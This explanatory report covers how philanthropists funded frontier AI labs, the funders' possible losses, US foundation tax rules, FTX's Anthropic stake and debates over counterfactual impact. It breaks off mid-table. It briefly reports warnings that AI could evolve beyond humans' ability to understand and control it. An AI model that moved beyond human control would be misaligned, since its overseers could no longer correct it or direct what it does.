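# Philanthropic Funding of Frontier AI Labs and How to Judge Its Risks

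## Who has paid for frontier AI labs, and how

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability of its time. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Large companies and financial investors now supply most of the money, but several of these labs began with money from wealthy individuals and charitable foundations. Many of these early funders thought the technology was dangerous and wanted a say in its development. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, have each put money into three of the four labs.

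A funder here means a person or foundation that gives or lends money to a lab, or invests in one, at least partly for a public purpose. A cloud company that buys shares to secure a customer is an ordinary investor. In practice, the distinction is not always clear. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, bought shares in Anthropic in 2021 and also runs a science philanthropy, and outsiders can't tell how much of that purchase was charity.

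### The forms the money takes

The simplest form of funding is a gift, for which the donor gets neither shares nor repayment. The recipient is usually a nonprofit, an organisation that has no owners and may not distribute its surplus to private individuals. Some gifts are made in forms other than cash. Musk paid the rent on OpenAI's offices, and cloud companies gave it credits for computing time. Donors can also give indirectly. Musk sent part of his money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Fidelity that pass gifts on to charities. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of a 2026 federal court ruling in Musk's suit against OpenAI, he could advise those funds on where to send the money but no longer owned it.

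A pledge is a promise to give money later. Some pledges are binding contracts, but many are just announcements, which cost the funder nothing until the money is paid.

A lab must repay a loan unless the lender forgives it, which turns the loan into a gift. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, lent the lab $3.75 million and then forgave all of it, according to TechStory. Convertible notes are loans that later convert into shares, and Anthropic has raised money with them.

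Shares, or equity, make the holder a part-owner of a company. Voting shares let the holder help elect directors and decide other company questions, while non-voting shares carry only a claim on the company's value. Anthropic has both. The newsletter thezvi, citing the prospectus Anthropic published before its stock market listing, describes Class A shares with votes, meant for the public, and Class N shares without votes, which go to Google and Amazon among others. Voting rights hardly matter to a funder who only wants a return, but they may be the whole reason to buy shares for one who wants influence.

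Shareholders also have limited liability, which means they can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts or damages. If a lab owes $10 billion in damages and cannot pay, a shareholder who invested $1 million loses only that amount.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's operating company took this form only in October 2025 (OpenAI, *Our structure*), and the original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it.

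### Who paid what

The table lists the main payments by funders, with two commercial totals at the bottom for scale. OpenAI's cash total already includes the rows for Musk and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

| Lab | Who paid | When | Form | Amount | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Tallinn, Musk and others | Before Google bought it in 2014 | Shares | Early-stage stakes | Press accounts |
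| OpenAI | Nine named people and organisations | December 2015 | Pledge | $1 billion | OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI | All donors | Mostly 2016–2019 | Gifts of cash | $133–137 million | OpenAI's count; tax filings |
| OpenAI | Musk (part of the cash total) | 2016–2020 | Gifts, including rent | About $38 million | Court ruling |
| OpenAI | Open Philanthropy (part of the cash total) | From March 2017 | Gift over three years | $30 million | Funder's grant page |
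| OpenAI | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Early years | Computing credits and discounts | $1.8 million from Amazon, $50 million or more from each of the others | OpenAI's count |
| Anthropic | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz, Schmidt, James McClave, Center for Emerging Risk Research | 2021 | Shares (Series A) | $124 million | Deal database |
| Anthropic | Sam Bankman-Fried (lead) and others | April 2022 | Shares (Series B) | $580 million | Anthropic's announcement |
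| OpenAI | Microsoft | 2019–2024 | Claims on profit | $13.75 billion | Court ruling |
| Anthropic | All investors | To June 2026 | All capital raised | $141.1 billion | Prospectus, as quoted in the press |

DeepMind's backers held shares in a private London company and gave up their stake when Google bought it. The purchase also helped bring about the next lab, OpenAI. Its founders agreed in 2015 that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

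The $1 billion was a pledge rather than a budget. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) includes the email in which Musk told them that $100 million would sound hopeless, proposed announcing $1 billion, and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." In the announcement that followed, OpenAI named nine funders, including Musk, Altman, Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business, and said they had committed the full sum. OpenAI added in the same sentence that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years.

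About 14% of the money pledged to OpenAI arrived in cash. OpenAI (2024), in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, put cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. TechStory reports that donations in tax filings add up to $133.2 million through 2021, and that YC Research, one of the nine named funders, never gave anything. The $3.8 million difference between the totals is close to the size of Altman's forgiven loan, which may explain it or may be a coincidence.

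The best figure for Musk's own contribution is approximately $38 million, which the court treated as undisputed. He once claimed to have given $100 million and later $50 million, and OpenAI's figure is "less than $45M". Of the $38 million, $12.7 million was office rent. The remaining $25 million or so corresponds to about five of the $5 million quarterly payments he made in 2016 and 2017. He stopped those payments in a quarrel over whether the lab should become a company and who would run it. He kept paying the rent until September 2020, but he did not cover what the others failed to provide.

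Musk's withdrawal hurt OpenAI. Hoffman stepped in to pay salaries, and the lab looked for new donors. When it announced Musk's departure from the board, it also announced several new donors, including Tallinn, the games executive Gabe Newell and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. OpenAI still raised just under $50 million in 2018 against a goal of $100 million, according to coverage of the 2026 trial in techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, and Altman recalled "running the org on a shoestring".

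Open Philanthropy's grant is the best-documented gift to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $10 million a year for three years in general support, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. If Open Philanthropy paid the whole grant and OpenAI's total includes it, Musk and Open Philanthropy together supplied about half the cash the nonprofit ever received.

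Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and its funders bought shares. MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* lists five investors in the first large round, including a nonprofit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, but does not give the amount each invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round a year later. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold the stake. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay's founder, took a stake in 2024 with the stated aim of helping Anthropic keep its ethical commitments.

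### How commercial money overtook donations

In 2017, the founders of OpenAI began to estimate how much computing power their goal would take. They concluded that it would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected to raise as a charity. Musk agreed, writing to them in December 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, at $4.6 million, and that of a successor at more than $100 million. All the cash donations OpenAI ever received would have paid for roughly thirty GPT-3 training runs or one run of the successor, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

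In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and began to sell stakes in it. The subsidiary's first round raised over $100 million, nearly as much as the nonprofit had collected in cash. The court ruling on FindLaw lists Microsoft's investments as $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion in March 2021, $10 billion agreed in January 2023 and $750 million in late 2024. The total is $13.75 billion, about a hundred times the cash donations. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives a much larger figure of more than $100 billion since 2019. That figure presumably includes Microsoft's spending on data centres to serve OpenAI as well as the price of its stake, and the two should be kept separate.

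Anthropic had raised even more, $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026, according to thezvi and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, which both cite the prospectus. Tallinn's early round accounts for less than 0.1% of that sum, and his and Bankman-Fried's together account for half a percent. A single later round, the Series H, brought in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic says it was led by four professional investors, Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Both also sell Anthropic computing power, so part of their money comes back to them as revenue. At the end of June, Anthropic still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, equal to 93% of the total it had raised.

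These small percentages are a poor guide to how much the early money mattered, because funding that arrives when no bank or cloud company will pay may decide whether a lab exists. But they do show that no foundation can now expect influence over a leading lab merely because the lab needs its money. Charities' largest holdings in the field are shares they already own. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) reports that the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025.

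### Labs that took other routes

After failing to get control of OpenAI, Musk launched xAI, a lab he controlled, in 2023. OpenAI says that in 2017 he had asked for majority ownership, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. He used his fortune and reputation to start xAI, though outside investors bought in too. It has since become part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. An owner with that much money doesn't need donors, so he doesn't have to accept any conditions they might set.

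Other groups kept relying on donations. EleutherAI began as an online community trying to build an open alternative to GPT-3, and became a nonprofit in early 2023. Its 2025 budget was under $3 million. Its head, Stella Biderman, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that she had turned down a venture capitalist who offered to raise $100 million if the group gave up its charitable status. EleutherAI no longer tries to build the largest open models, "because there are other people doing it". It now studies how AI systems reach decisions and maintains training datasets.

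The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is the closer comparison to OpenAI. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014, a year before OpenAI, and endowed it with $125 million, which gave it about as much donated money as OpenAI had. It remained a nonprofit and still releases open models, but it increasingly does work that companies neglect, such as developing software that detects illegal fishing.

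This is a small sample, and cost alone did not force either group out, since Biderman had an offer and refused it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is also an awkward case because it claimed to have trained a competitive chatbot for only about $6 million, although training is only part of a lab's spending. Still, of these three nonprofits with similar early ambitions, only the one that sold stakes to investors stayed at the frontier. A donor who wants to fund a frontier lab should expect it either to fall behind or to take on shareholders whose investment soon far exceeds the gift.

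### Two questions about loss

Funders chose to put their money at risk, but frontier AI may also endanger people who had no part in that choice. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people who took no part in the decision, such as the harm river pollution does to people downstream. The possible harms from frontier AI are much greater. In its prospectus, Mint reports, Anthropic warns investors that AI could lead to new bioweapons and could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control". Such outcomes belong to the catastrophic tail, meaning they are improbable but so harmful that they can dominate the average.

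Anyone who funds a frontier lab, or judges a decision to fund one, therefore has to establish separately whether the funder's loss is bounded and whether the harm to others is bounded.

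## Working out how much the funder can lose

A funder's loss is bounded when it has a known maximum. That maximum depends mainly on the form of the payment and is usually the amount paid. But US tax law can raise it for foundations, and some losses from funding a lab depend little on the size of the payment.

### The maximum loss for each form of money

A donor loses the whole gift on the day it pays. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI could cost it at most $30 million, whatever OpenAI did afterwards.

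A funder cannot lose money on a non-binding pledge until it pays. A binding pledge can cost the full amount, even if the lab has since changed course. Open-ended promises are riskier still. Musk offered to cover whatever other donors to OpenAI did not provide. OpenAI received only $137 million of the promised $1 billion in cash, so if his offer had been a contract, it could have cost him more than $860 million on top of his actual gifts.

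A lender can lose the sum lent and any unpaid interest. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption listed a $10 million loan from Altman among its assets, according to TRT World, so he stood to lose $10 million plus interest. He appears to have lost only the $3.75 million that he forgave. OpenAI may have repaid the rest or never drawn it. A funder can also guarantee a lab's bank loan. The funder pays nothing at first but can lose the full guaranteed sum.

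A buyer of shares can lose at most the price paid. This limited liability exists because the law treats a company as a separate person that signs contracts and owes debts in its own name. Someone who wins a lawsuit against a lab therefore collects from the lab's own cash, computers and patents, and the people it harmed bear any losses it can't cover.

In rare cases, courts hold owners liable for a company's debts because they used the company as a front or mixed its money with their own. This is known as piercing the corporate veil. It is unlikely to happen to an investor who owns a few percent of a lab and has no part in running it. A founder who owns most of a lab and moves money between it and his other companies is at greater risk.

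### What US tax law adds for foundations

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. Two US taxes can make it lose more on a lab than it paid for the shares. Neither tax applies to individuals who invest their own money.

Section 4944 of the U.S. Internal Revenue Code taxes investments that jeopardise a foundation's charitable purpose. The foundation owes 10% of the amount invested for each year or part of a year until it sells or the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) bills it. If it still holds the investment at that point, it owes another 25%. The U.S. Code's *Taxes on investments which jeopardize charitable purpose* (2011) lists both rates, and the 10% rate is still in the current U.S. Code.

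Suppose a foundation puts $10 million into a lab's shares, the IRS objects in the second year, and the foundation refuses to sell. It owes $2 million in initial tax and $2.5 million in additional tax. If the shares then become worthless, the foundation has lost $14.5 million on a $10 million investment. Managers who knowingly approved the purchase also owe tax, capped at $10,000 per investment, and those who refuse to sell owe up to $20,000 more.

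The IRS asks whether the managers used ordinary care and prudence when they invested, given the foundation's long-term and short-term needs. It disregards hindsight, so a bad result does not trigger the tax. Because the foundation's needs count, a $10 million stake in a lab is much easier to defend for a foundation with $1 billion than for one with $12 million.

Section 4944(c) exempts programme-related investments, which foundations make to advance their charitable work. The IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)* gives three tests: the main purpose must be charitable, scientific, educational or similar; neither income nor a rise in value may be a significant purpose; and the foundation may not invest to influence legislation or elections. The foundation must also be able to say that it would not have invested without the link to its charitable work.

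One of the agency's examples resembles an investment in a young AI lab. A foundation buys shares in a drug company on the condition that the company publishes its research and sells a vaccine to poor people at a price they can afford. The foundation expects a below-market return, and commercial investors would not have paid for the work. In another example, a foundation buys $100,000 of ordinary company shares and spends the dividends on charity. That purchase does not qualify because the investment itself does nothing for the charitable purpose.

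By the same reasoning, a foundation that bought $5 million of shares in a new lab would have a fair claim to the exemption if the lab had to publish its safety research and ordinary investors had refused those terms. A foundation that joined Anthropic's Series H round would have a much weaker claim, because professional investors were buying on the same terms. Equal terms don't always rule out the exemption, though, since the IRS also allows a foundation to buy shares in a recycling business alongside commercial investors if the business could not raise enough money from them alone.

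The exemption can lapse if the lab starts to serve private or illegal purposes. Tax can then begin 30 days after the foundation learns of the change, so a foundation that relies on the exemption has to keep watching the lab.

Failing the tests does not make an investment taxable. The IRS's *Investments Made for Charitable Purposes* (2015) covers investments made for a charitable purpose but also with a serious interest in profit. Adler & Colvin's *IRS clarifies position on private foundation mission related investments under section 4944* (2015), a law firm's explanation of that notice, concludes that the charitable purpose may help such an investment avoid the tax. A foundation that wants both influence over a lab and a return on its money would probably rely on this rule.

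Section 4943 of the U.S. tax code limits how much of a business a foundation may own. According to the IRS, Congress passed it in 1969 to stop people from keeping control of their companies by moving the shares into foundations. A foundation may hold up to 20% of a company's voting shares, minus the percentage held by its "disqualified persons", who include its main donors, its managers and their families. The limit rises to 35% if people unconnected to the foundation control the company. A foundation with no more than 2% of the votes and 2% of the total value is exempt. Donor-advised funds face the same limit.

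Suppose a foundation buys 15% of a lab's voting shares and its main donor already owns 10%. The foundation may hold only 10%, so it has an excess of 5 percentage points. If that excess is worth $50 million, the foundation owes $5 million a year in tax. If it still holds the excess when the IRS sends its bill, it owes another $100 million, since the second tax is 200% of the excess. According to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, the agency cancels the 200% tax if the foundation disposes of the whole excess within a correction period.

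A foundation has five years to sell an excess that it received as a gift, and the IRS can allow five more if the gift was unusually large and complicated. This grace period doesn't apply to an excess that the foundation bought. The difference matters most to foundations whose wealth is mostly lab shares.

Non-voting shares generally don't count towards the limit, as long as the disqualified persons together hold no more than 20% of the votes. A foundation that only wants a return can therefore own a large non-voting stake in a lab, but the limit still applies if it wants voting shares to influence the lab.

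### Costs beyond the sum paid

If a donor goes bankrupt, the people running the bankruptcy can sue to recover gifts that the donor made while insolvent or as part of a fraud. This is most dangerous for intermediaries, because a charity that collected $10 million from such a donor and passed it on to a lab may have to repay money it no longer has. A donor may also sue over a gift, as Musk did when he tried to recover his gifts for the charity. Each side in a US lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, even if it wins, so a dispute over a small gift can cost more than the gift.

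Funders who take board seats take on personal duties of care and loyalty, and limited liability does not protect them if they breach those duties. Companies usually promise to cover their directors' legal costs and buy insurance for them, but the promise is worth little if the lab is bankrupt, and the insurance has limits and excludes deliberate wrongdoing. When Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, the most money Open Philanthropy could lose was its $30 million grant, but that cap did not apply to claims against him as a director.

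Nobody can state a maximum for damage to a funder's reputation. A foundation that backed a lab as the responsible choice will share the blame if the lab causes an accident. If it holds shares, people may also give less weight to what it says about AI policy. Selling the shares ends the financial interest but doesn't undo the decision to back the lab.

Shares in a private company can be hard to sell. FTX's bankruptcy estate, which took over the failed cryptocurrency exchange's assets, first tried to sell its Anthropic stake in June 2023 but paused the sale after months of checks by bidders. It got a court's permission to sell only in February 2024, according to CoinDesk's *FTX Estate Can Sell Near 8% Stake in AI StartUp Anthropic* (2024). A delay like this makes the maximum loss more likely, though no larger, because an investor who sees trouble coming may not be able to sell in time. The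 delay is worse for a foundation above the section 4943 limit, which has to sell to avoid the 200% tax.

Finally, money paid to a lab could have done good elsewhere. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million. If it could have saved one life for every $5,000 it gave to health charities, an illustrative figure, the same money could have saved 6,000 lives. A funder shouldn't add those lives to the $30 million as a second loss, because they are what the money could have bought. A share purchase is different, because an investor who gets the money back can still give it away later, so the only loss may be the delay.

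### The FTX stake in Anthropic

The simple rule also assumes that funders risk their own money, which Sam Bankman-Fried did not do. FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research put about $500 million into non-voting Anthropic shares in 2021 and 2022. He later said he cared about AI companies being responsible and that Anthropic seemed far more committed to this than its main rivals. On paper, the most he could lose was about $500 million.

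The money belonged to FTX's customers. A run on deposits in November 2022 revealed that $8 billion was missing from their accounts, according to HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*, a compilation of press reports. Bankman-Fried had spent the missing money on property, political donations and start-ups, including Anthropic. Although the Anthropic investment was making money, Judge Lewis Kaplan compared him to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins, and sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud and conspiracy.

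iProUP's *FTX vendió su participación en Anthropic para pagar deudas* reports that the estate sold the stake in two batches in 2024, 29.47 million shares for $884 million and about 15 million more for $452 million. At $30 a share, the total was $1.34 billion, which was $836 million more than FTX had paid. That was a decent price at the time. CoinDesk valued Anthropic at $15 billion, which would make the estate's 7.84% stake worth about $1.18 billion.

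Anthropic's shares have since become far more valuable. The estate sold 44.54 million shares, and Anthropic split each share into ten on September 17, 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, so the old stake would be 445.4 million shares today. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in the November listing, and they closed the first day at $97.17, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. The table shows what the 445.4 million shares would be worth at these prices and at those of earlier funding rounds.

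| Event | Price per share, adjusted for the split | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| FTX's purchase, 2021–2022 | $1.12 | $0.5 billion |
| Estate's sales, 2024 | $3.00 | $1.34 billion |
| Series E, March 2025 | $5.61 | $2.5 billion |
| Series F, September 2025 | $14.10 | $6.3 billion |
| Series G, February 2026 | $25.91 | $11.5 billion |
| Series H, May 2026 | $58.90 | $26.2 billion |
| Listing price, November 2026 | $83.00 | $37.0 billion |
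| First-day close | $97.17 | $43.3 billion |

These figures need no further correction for dilution, the fall in a holder's percentage when a company issues new shares. FTX's stake in Anthropic began at about 13.5%, had fallen to 7.84% by January 2024, and would be roughly 2.5% now. But an earlier investor still holds the same number of shares, and the market price already reflects the new ones. Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that its $43.3 billion figure ignores later dilution. iProUP repeats an estimate of $117.6 billion, which is exactly 7.84% of $1.5 trillion, so whoever made it probably applied the 2024 percentage to the 2026 valuation.

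The estate could not have counted on getting $37 billion in cash. Restrictions on sales might have delayed the money, taxes might have reduced it, and selling so many shares at once would have pushed the price down.

Some customers had wanted the estate to wait. One of them, Sunil Kavuri, said he had foreseen that the stake would become one of the estate's most valuable assets. But the estate's job was to repay people whose money had been missing for more than a year, and most of the gain came in 2026. The IRS's standard for foundations ignores hindsight, and it seems fair to apply it here too.

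FTX's customers carried the risk, though none of them had agreed to invest in an AI lab. If Anthropic had failed before the estate sold its shares, customers would have had $1.34 billion less to share, about a sixth of the money missing from their accounts. They benefited from Anthropic's success only up to the 2024 sale price. The court valued their claims at the low cryptocurrency prices of November 2022. The repayment plan promised most customers at least 118% of that value, according to Minfin, and iProUP reports that payments had reached 105% by July 2026. Customers who had held Bitcoin were repaid in dollars and missed its recovery. Even if the estate had kept the shares, some of the extra money might have gone to regulators, who had agreed to wait until customers were repaid before collecting on their own claims of about $9 billion.

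The later gains went to the investors who bought the shares in 2024, including the trading firm Jane Street and funds linked to Abu Dhabi. If they kept every share until the listing, they made about $35.6 billion between them. Anthropic kept the $500 million in cash it had received for issuing the shares.

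## Estimating what the money changes

To find out what a payment changed, a funder has to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the payment. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the funder can only estimate it. For example, FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, but another investor might have supplied the same sum a few weeks later, so Anthropic's later success may not be due to FTX's money.

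A payment can help a lab start work sooner. It can also speed up the whole field, because a new lab adds research, publishes methods and pushes rivals to hurry. And it can change how the lab behaves, such as how long it tests a model before release. These effects are best estimated separately, because one may reduce risk while another increases it. For example, a payment that helps a careful lab start a year earlier may also speed up its careless rivals.

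### Tallinn's case for investing

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large round, invested again in 2022, and paid about $60 million in total. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in a 2023 interview, Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. The idea is that capable founders will get their money from somebody. If a worried investor fills the round, an indifferent one can't, so the lab gets the same cash on the same date but has an owner who will press for caution.

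Before investing in Anthropic, Tallinn asked its co-founder Dario Amodei to look for offers from venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*. He wanted to take another investor's place without adding resources that would speed up AI.

Funding one lab can add money to the field even if it displaces other investors' money dollar for dollar, because those investors still have their cash. Suppose Tallinn's $60 million displaced $60 million of venture capital, and the venture funds put a third of that into other AI companies. The field would then have $20 million more than it would have had without his money.

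When critics challenged the investment in 2025, Tallinn described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. In most alternative histories he could imagine, venture capital funded Anthropic from the start, as it did several other companies founded by people who had left OpenAI. He added that his giving rises with his wealth and that the world needs it more if AI advances quickly, which is a reason to hold AI shares as a hedge.

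CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* values his Anthropic stake at $15.6 billion at the listing price, about 260 times what he paid, though he can't sell yet. But when he invested in 2021, he did not expect Anthropic to be profitable, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, which relays a CNBC report. So profit is very unlikely to have been his main reason for investing, and a funder who copies him shouldn't count on a similar return.

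His argument is strongest if venture funds would have put up the money at once, because then his investment sped up nothing at Anthropic and the gains went to someone who intends to spend them on safety. But an investor whom the founders can easily replace has little bargaining power, so the same assumption makes it less likely that he changed how the lab behaves.

Tallinn himself had already given up on that last point. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded, had just petitioned AI labs to pause new research for six months, but Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign. Anthropic said it never signs petitions. Tallinn still considered it the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, and gave it credit for delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude. But he thought that even conscientious companies could no longer keep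 AI under control. He also had doubts from the start, because creating Anthropic was "proliferation" and might speed up development by adding a competitor.

In 2023 he was disappointed with how little the labs' behaviour had changed, and he did not withdraw that verdict when he defended his funding in 2025. He argued then that his money had probably done no harm, since he could not see that the world would obviously be better if he had declined. He allowed that the difference might still become apparent. In 2026 he told the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu that each stakeholder in Anthropic had less and less say as the company grew. He admired Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, a highly capable model, but said he had played no direct part in it.

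### Refusals and objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose "b-money" proposal preceded Bitcoin, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's initial round. He did not want to signal that another AI lab was a good idea, or that its founders were likely to be careful enough. He had formed his view of Amodei's approach to safety from a private document Amodei had written. He suspected that Anthropic was inviting people known for worrying about AI to gain their implicit endorsement. As he remembered the terms, the smaller investors would have pooled their money in a separate company whose manager cast all the votes, so he would have had no vote himself. He also feared that owning shares would bias him in Anthropic's favour.

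Dai's main objection holds even if the money was completely replaceable. A venture fund could have supplied the same cash the next day, but it could not have signaled that someone well known for worrying about AI thought the lab worth backing. A funder with a reputation for caution therefore has to estimate the effect of its name as well as its money.

The profit argument doesn't persuade Dai either. Much later, someone asked him whether he regretted missing a 350-fold return that he could have given away. He said no, partly because he finds it hard to identify people he could fund without a serious risk of making things worse. In his view, the profits could justify the investment only if giving them away would clearly do more good than harm, and he doubts that his own past giving met that standard.

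In 2025 critics broadened the point about endorsement, arguing that Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and other early backers had made Anthropic respectable to engineers who cared about safety, and that those engineers helped build a company that competed with OpenAI on capabilities. Several of Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, so in the critics' view the funders were backing people with a record of speeding AI up. The critics made a similar complaint about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. They also argued that investors tend not to criticize a lab publicly, because doing so risks exclusion from its next funding round and may lower the value of their shares.

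Tallinn replied that Anthropic would have raised an equivalent sum without him, perhaps at a better valuation. He said the founders simply did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He conceded it was plausible that pointing to sympathetic investors had helped with recruitment, though he wasn't sure. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 said that many of the critics' factual claims were wrong and that he would have quit and spoken out years ago if they were right, but he did not rebut them in detail. Another defender argued that if people who worry about AI refuse to build it, people who don't worry will take the jobs, and that this matters more than a small delay.

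Tallinn's concession about recruitment seems more important than he made it sound. A new lab consists mostly of its researchers, so if his name brought in even a few good ones who would otherwise have stayed away, it may have done more to speed up Anthropic than his $60 million did.

His claim about easy money also has a problem. Venture firms passed on Anthropic for years because they feared its unusual structure and its emphasis on safety over sales, according to Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* (October 2026). Some of this distance was Anthropic's choice, since it told investors that it wanted every venture firm to own less than 2%. And a firm that rejected Anthropic as it was might have backed the same founders on ordinary terms. If so, Tallinn's money let the founders keep a structure that venture firms disliked, but it did not determine whether the lab would exist.

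Tallinn more readily accepted the criticism that, although each funder may be right that somebody else would have paid, the lab might have to wait if all of them declined. He called this fair from the point of view of functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons the way they do, and so makes "somebody else would have paid" a poor excuse. Dai, however, did not want the theory's support, because he suspects that people reason too differently for one person's choice to stand for many others. He relies on ordinary ethics and game theory instead. Funders who know each other can act on the criticism without settling this disagreement by agreeing to decline together, although the agreement would not bind venture firms.

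### What an early stake in DeepMind bought

DeepMind is a useful test because its early investors no longer own shares in it. Tallinn was among the first to invest in the London lab and sat on its board until Google bought it in 2014, Semafor reports. He told the Estonian newspaper Äripäev that he invests in AI companies so that he can be present and talk to people, according to CzechCrunch.

Tallinn did get to talk to people, and he has known Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, since about 2011. But an early stake gives investors formal influence only until someone acquires the lab, and they profit from that sale. Even Hassabis now has to share control. Tallinn told Hsu he was pretty sure that much of Hassabis's effort went into navigating Google's internal politics.

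DeepMind would probably have started at about the same time without Tallinn's money, since it had other early backers. The backers may still have mattered as a group, because few investors took artificial general intelligence seriously at the time. DeepMind's sale to Google probably had a bigger effect on the field's pace. Google could pay for far more computing power than the original backers could, and its ownership of DeepMind then helped to prompt the founding of OpenAI. An early investor could not have reliably estimated either effect, but an investor estimating today how much a lab will speed up the field should allow for a buyer and for the rivals that the purchase may provoke.

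Tallinn's stake in DeepMind may have changed him more than it changed the company, but accounts differ on whether it started his concern about AI. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, writes that investing in DeepMind first raised Tallinn's concerns. He went on to co-found two organisations that study such risks. Semafor traces his concern to a four-hour conversation in 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns that AI could destroy humanity. DeepMind was founded in 2010, so on this account Tallinn was already worried when he invested.

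The two also disagree about OpenAI. Kahn calls Tallinn an early backer, and OpenAI named him as a donor. Semafor reports that he offered to pay for safety research but never gave any money. If Semafor is right, he has funded two of the leading labs rather than three.

### When one willing funder is enough

Dai and Tallinn considered the same lab at about the same time and came to opposite conclusions, and the lab got its money. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and the most optimistic estimate is likely to be too high.

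Suppose that funding a certain lab would do more harm than good. Ten funders consider it independently, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would do more good than harm. The chance that all ten decline is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one funds the lab is about 89%. With three funders, it is about 49%. Each additional funder who can act alone, even a careful one, makes the mistake more likely.

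A funder who finds that nine informed people have refused should therefore treat their refusals as evidence against the investment. The funder can ask them for their reasons, or agree beforehand to pay only if most of the group approves. Tallinn did at least discuss the matter, around the time he invested, with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. He hesitated because he worried that investing might signal approval, but he went ahead.

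The curse is weaker if a round needs several funders, as Anthropic's first round did, or if the funders share the same information and so tend to make the same mistakes. Caution also achieves less when people outside the group are ready to fund the lab, since a venture fund can finance it even if ten philanthropists all decline. Giving every member a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member then decides and a good lab may go without money.

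### A worked estimate of the delay

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real lab. Suppose a funder believes there is a 90% chance that replacement money would arrive after 3 months and a 10% chance that the lab would have to wait 24 months. The gift then brings the lab forward by this much on average:

0.9 × 3 months + 0.1 × 24 months = 5.1 months

The long wait is unlikely, but it contributes 2.4 of the 5.1 months. If the lab accounts for a tenth of the field's pace, the field gains 0.51 months, or about 15 days.

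The tenth should be the share the lab will have at the date the funder cares about, such as the arrival of dangerous systems, because a lab that starts five months late will probably stay about five months behind its own schedule for years. A start-up with twenty researchers may add almost nothing to the field's pace in its first year and a great deal five years later.

The next table changes the assumptions one at a time, then combines them.

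| Assumption | Lab brought forward by | Field brought forward by |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.1 months | 0.51 months |
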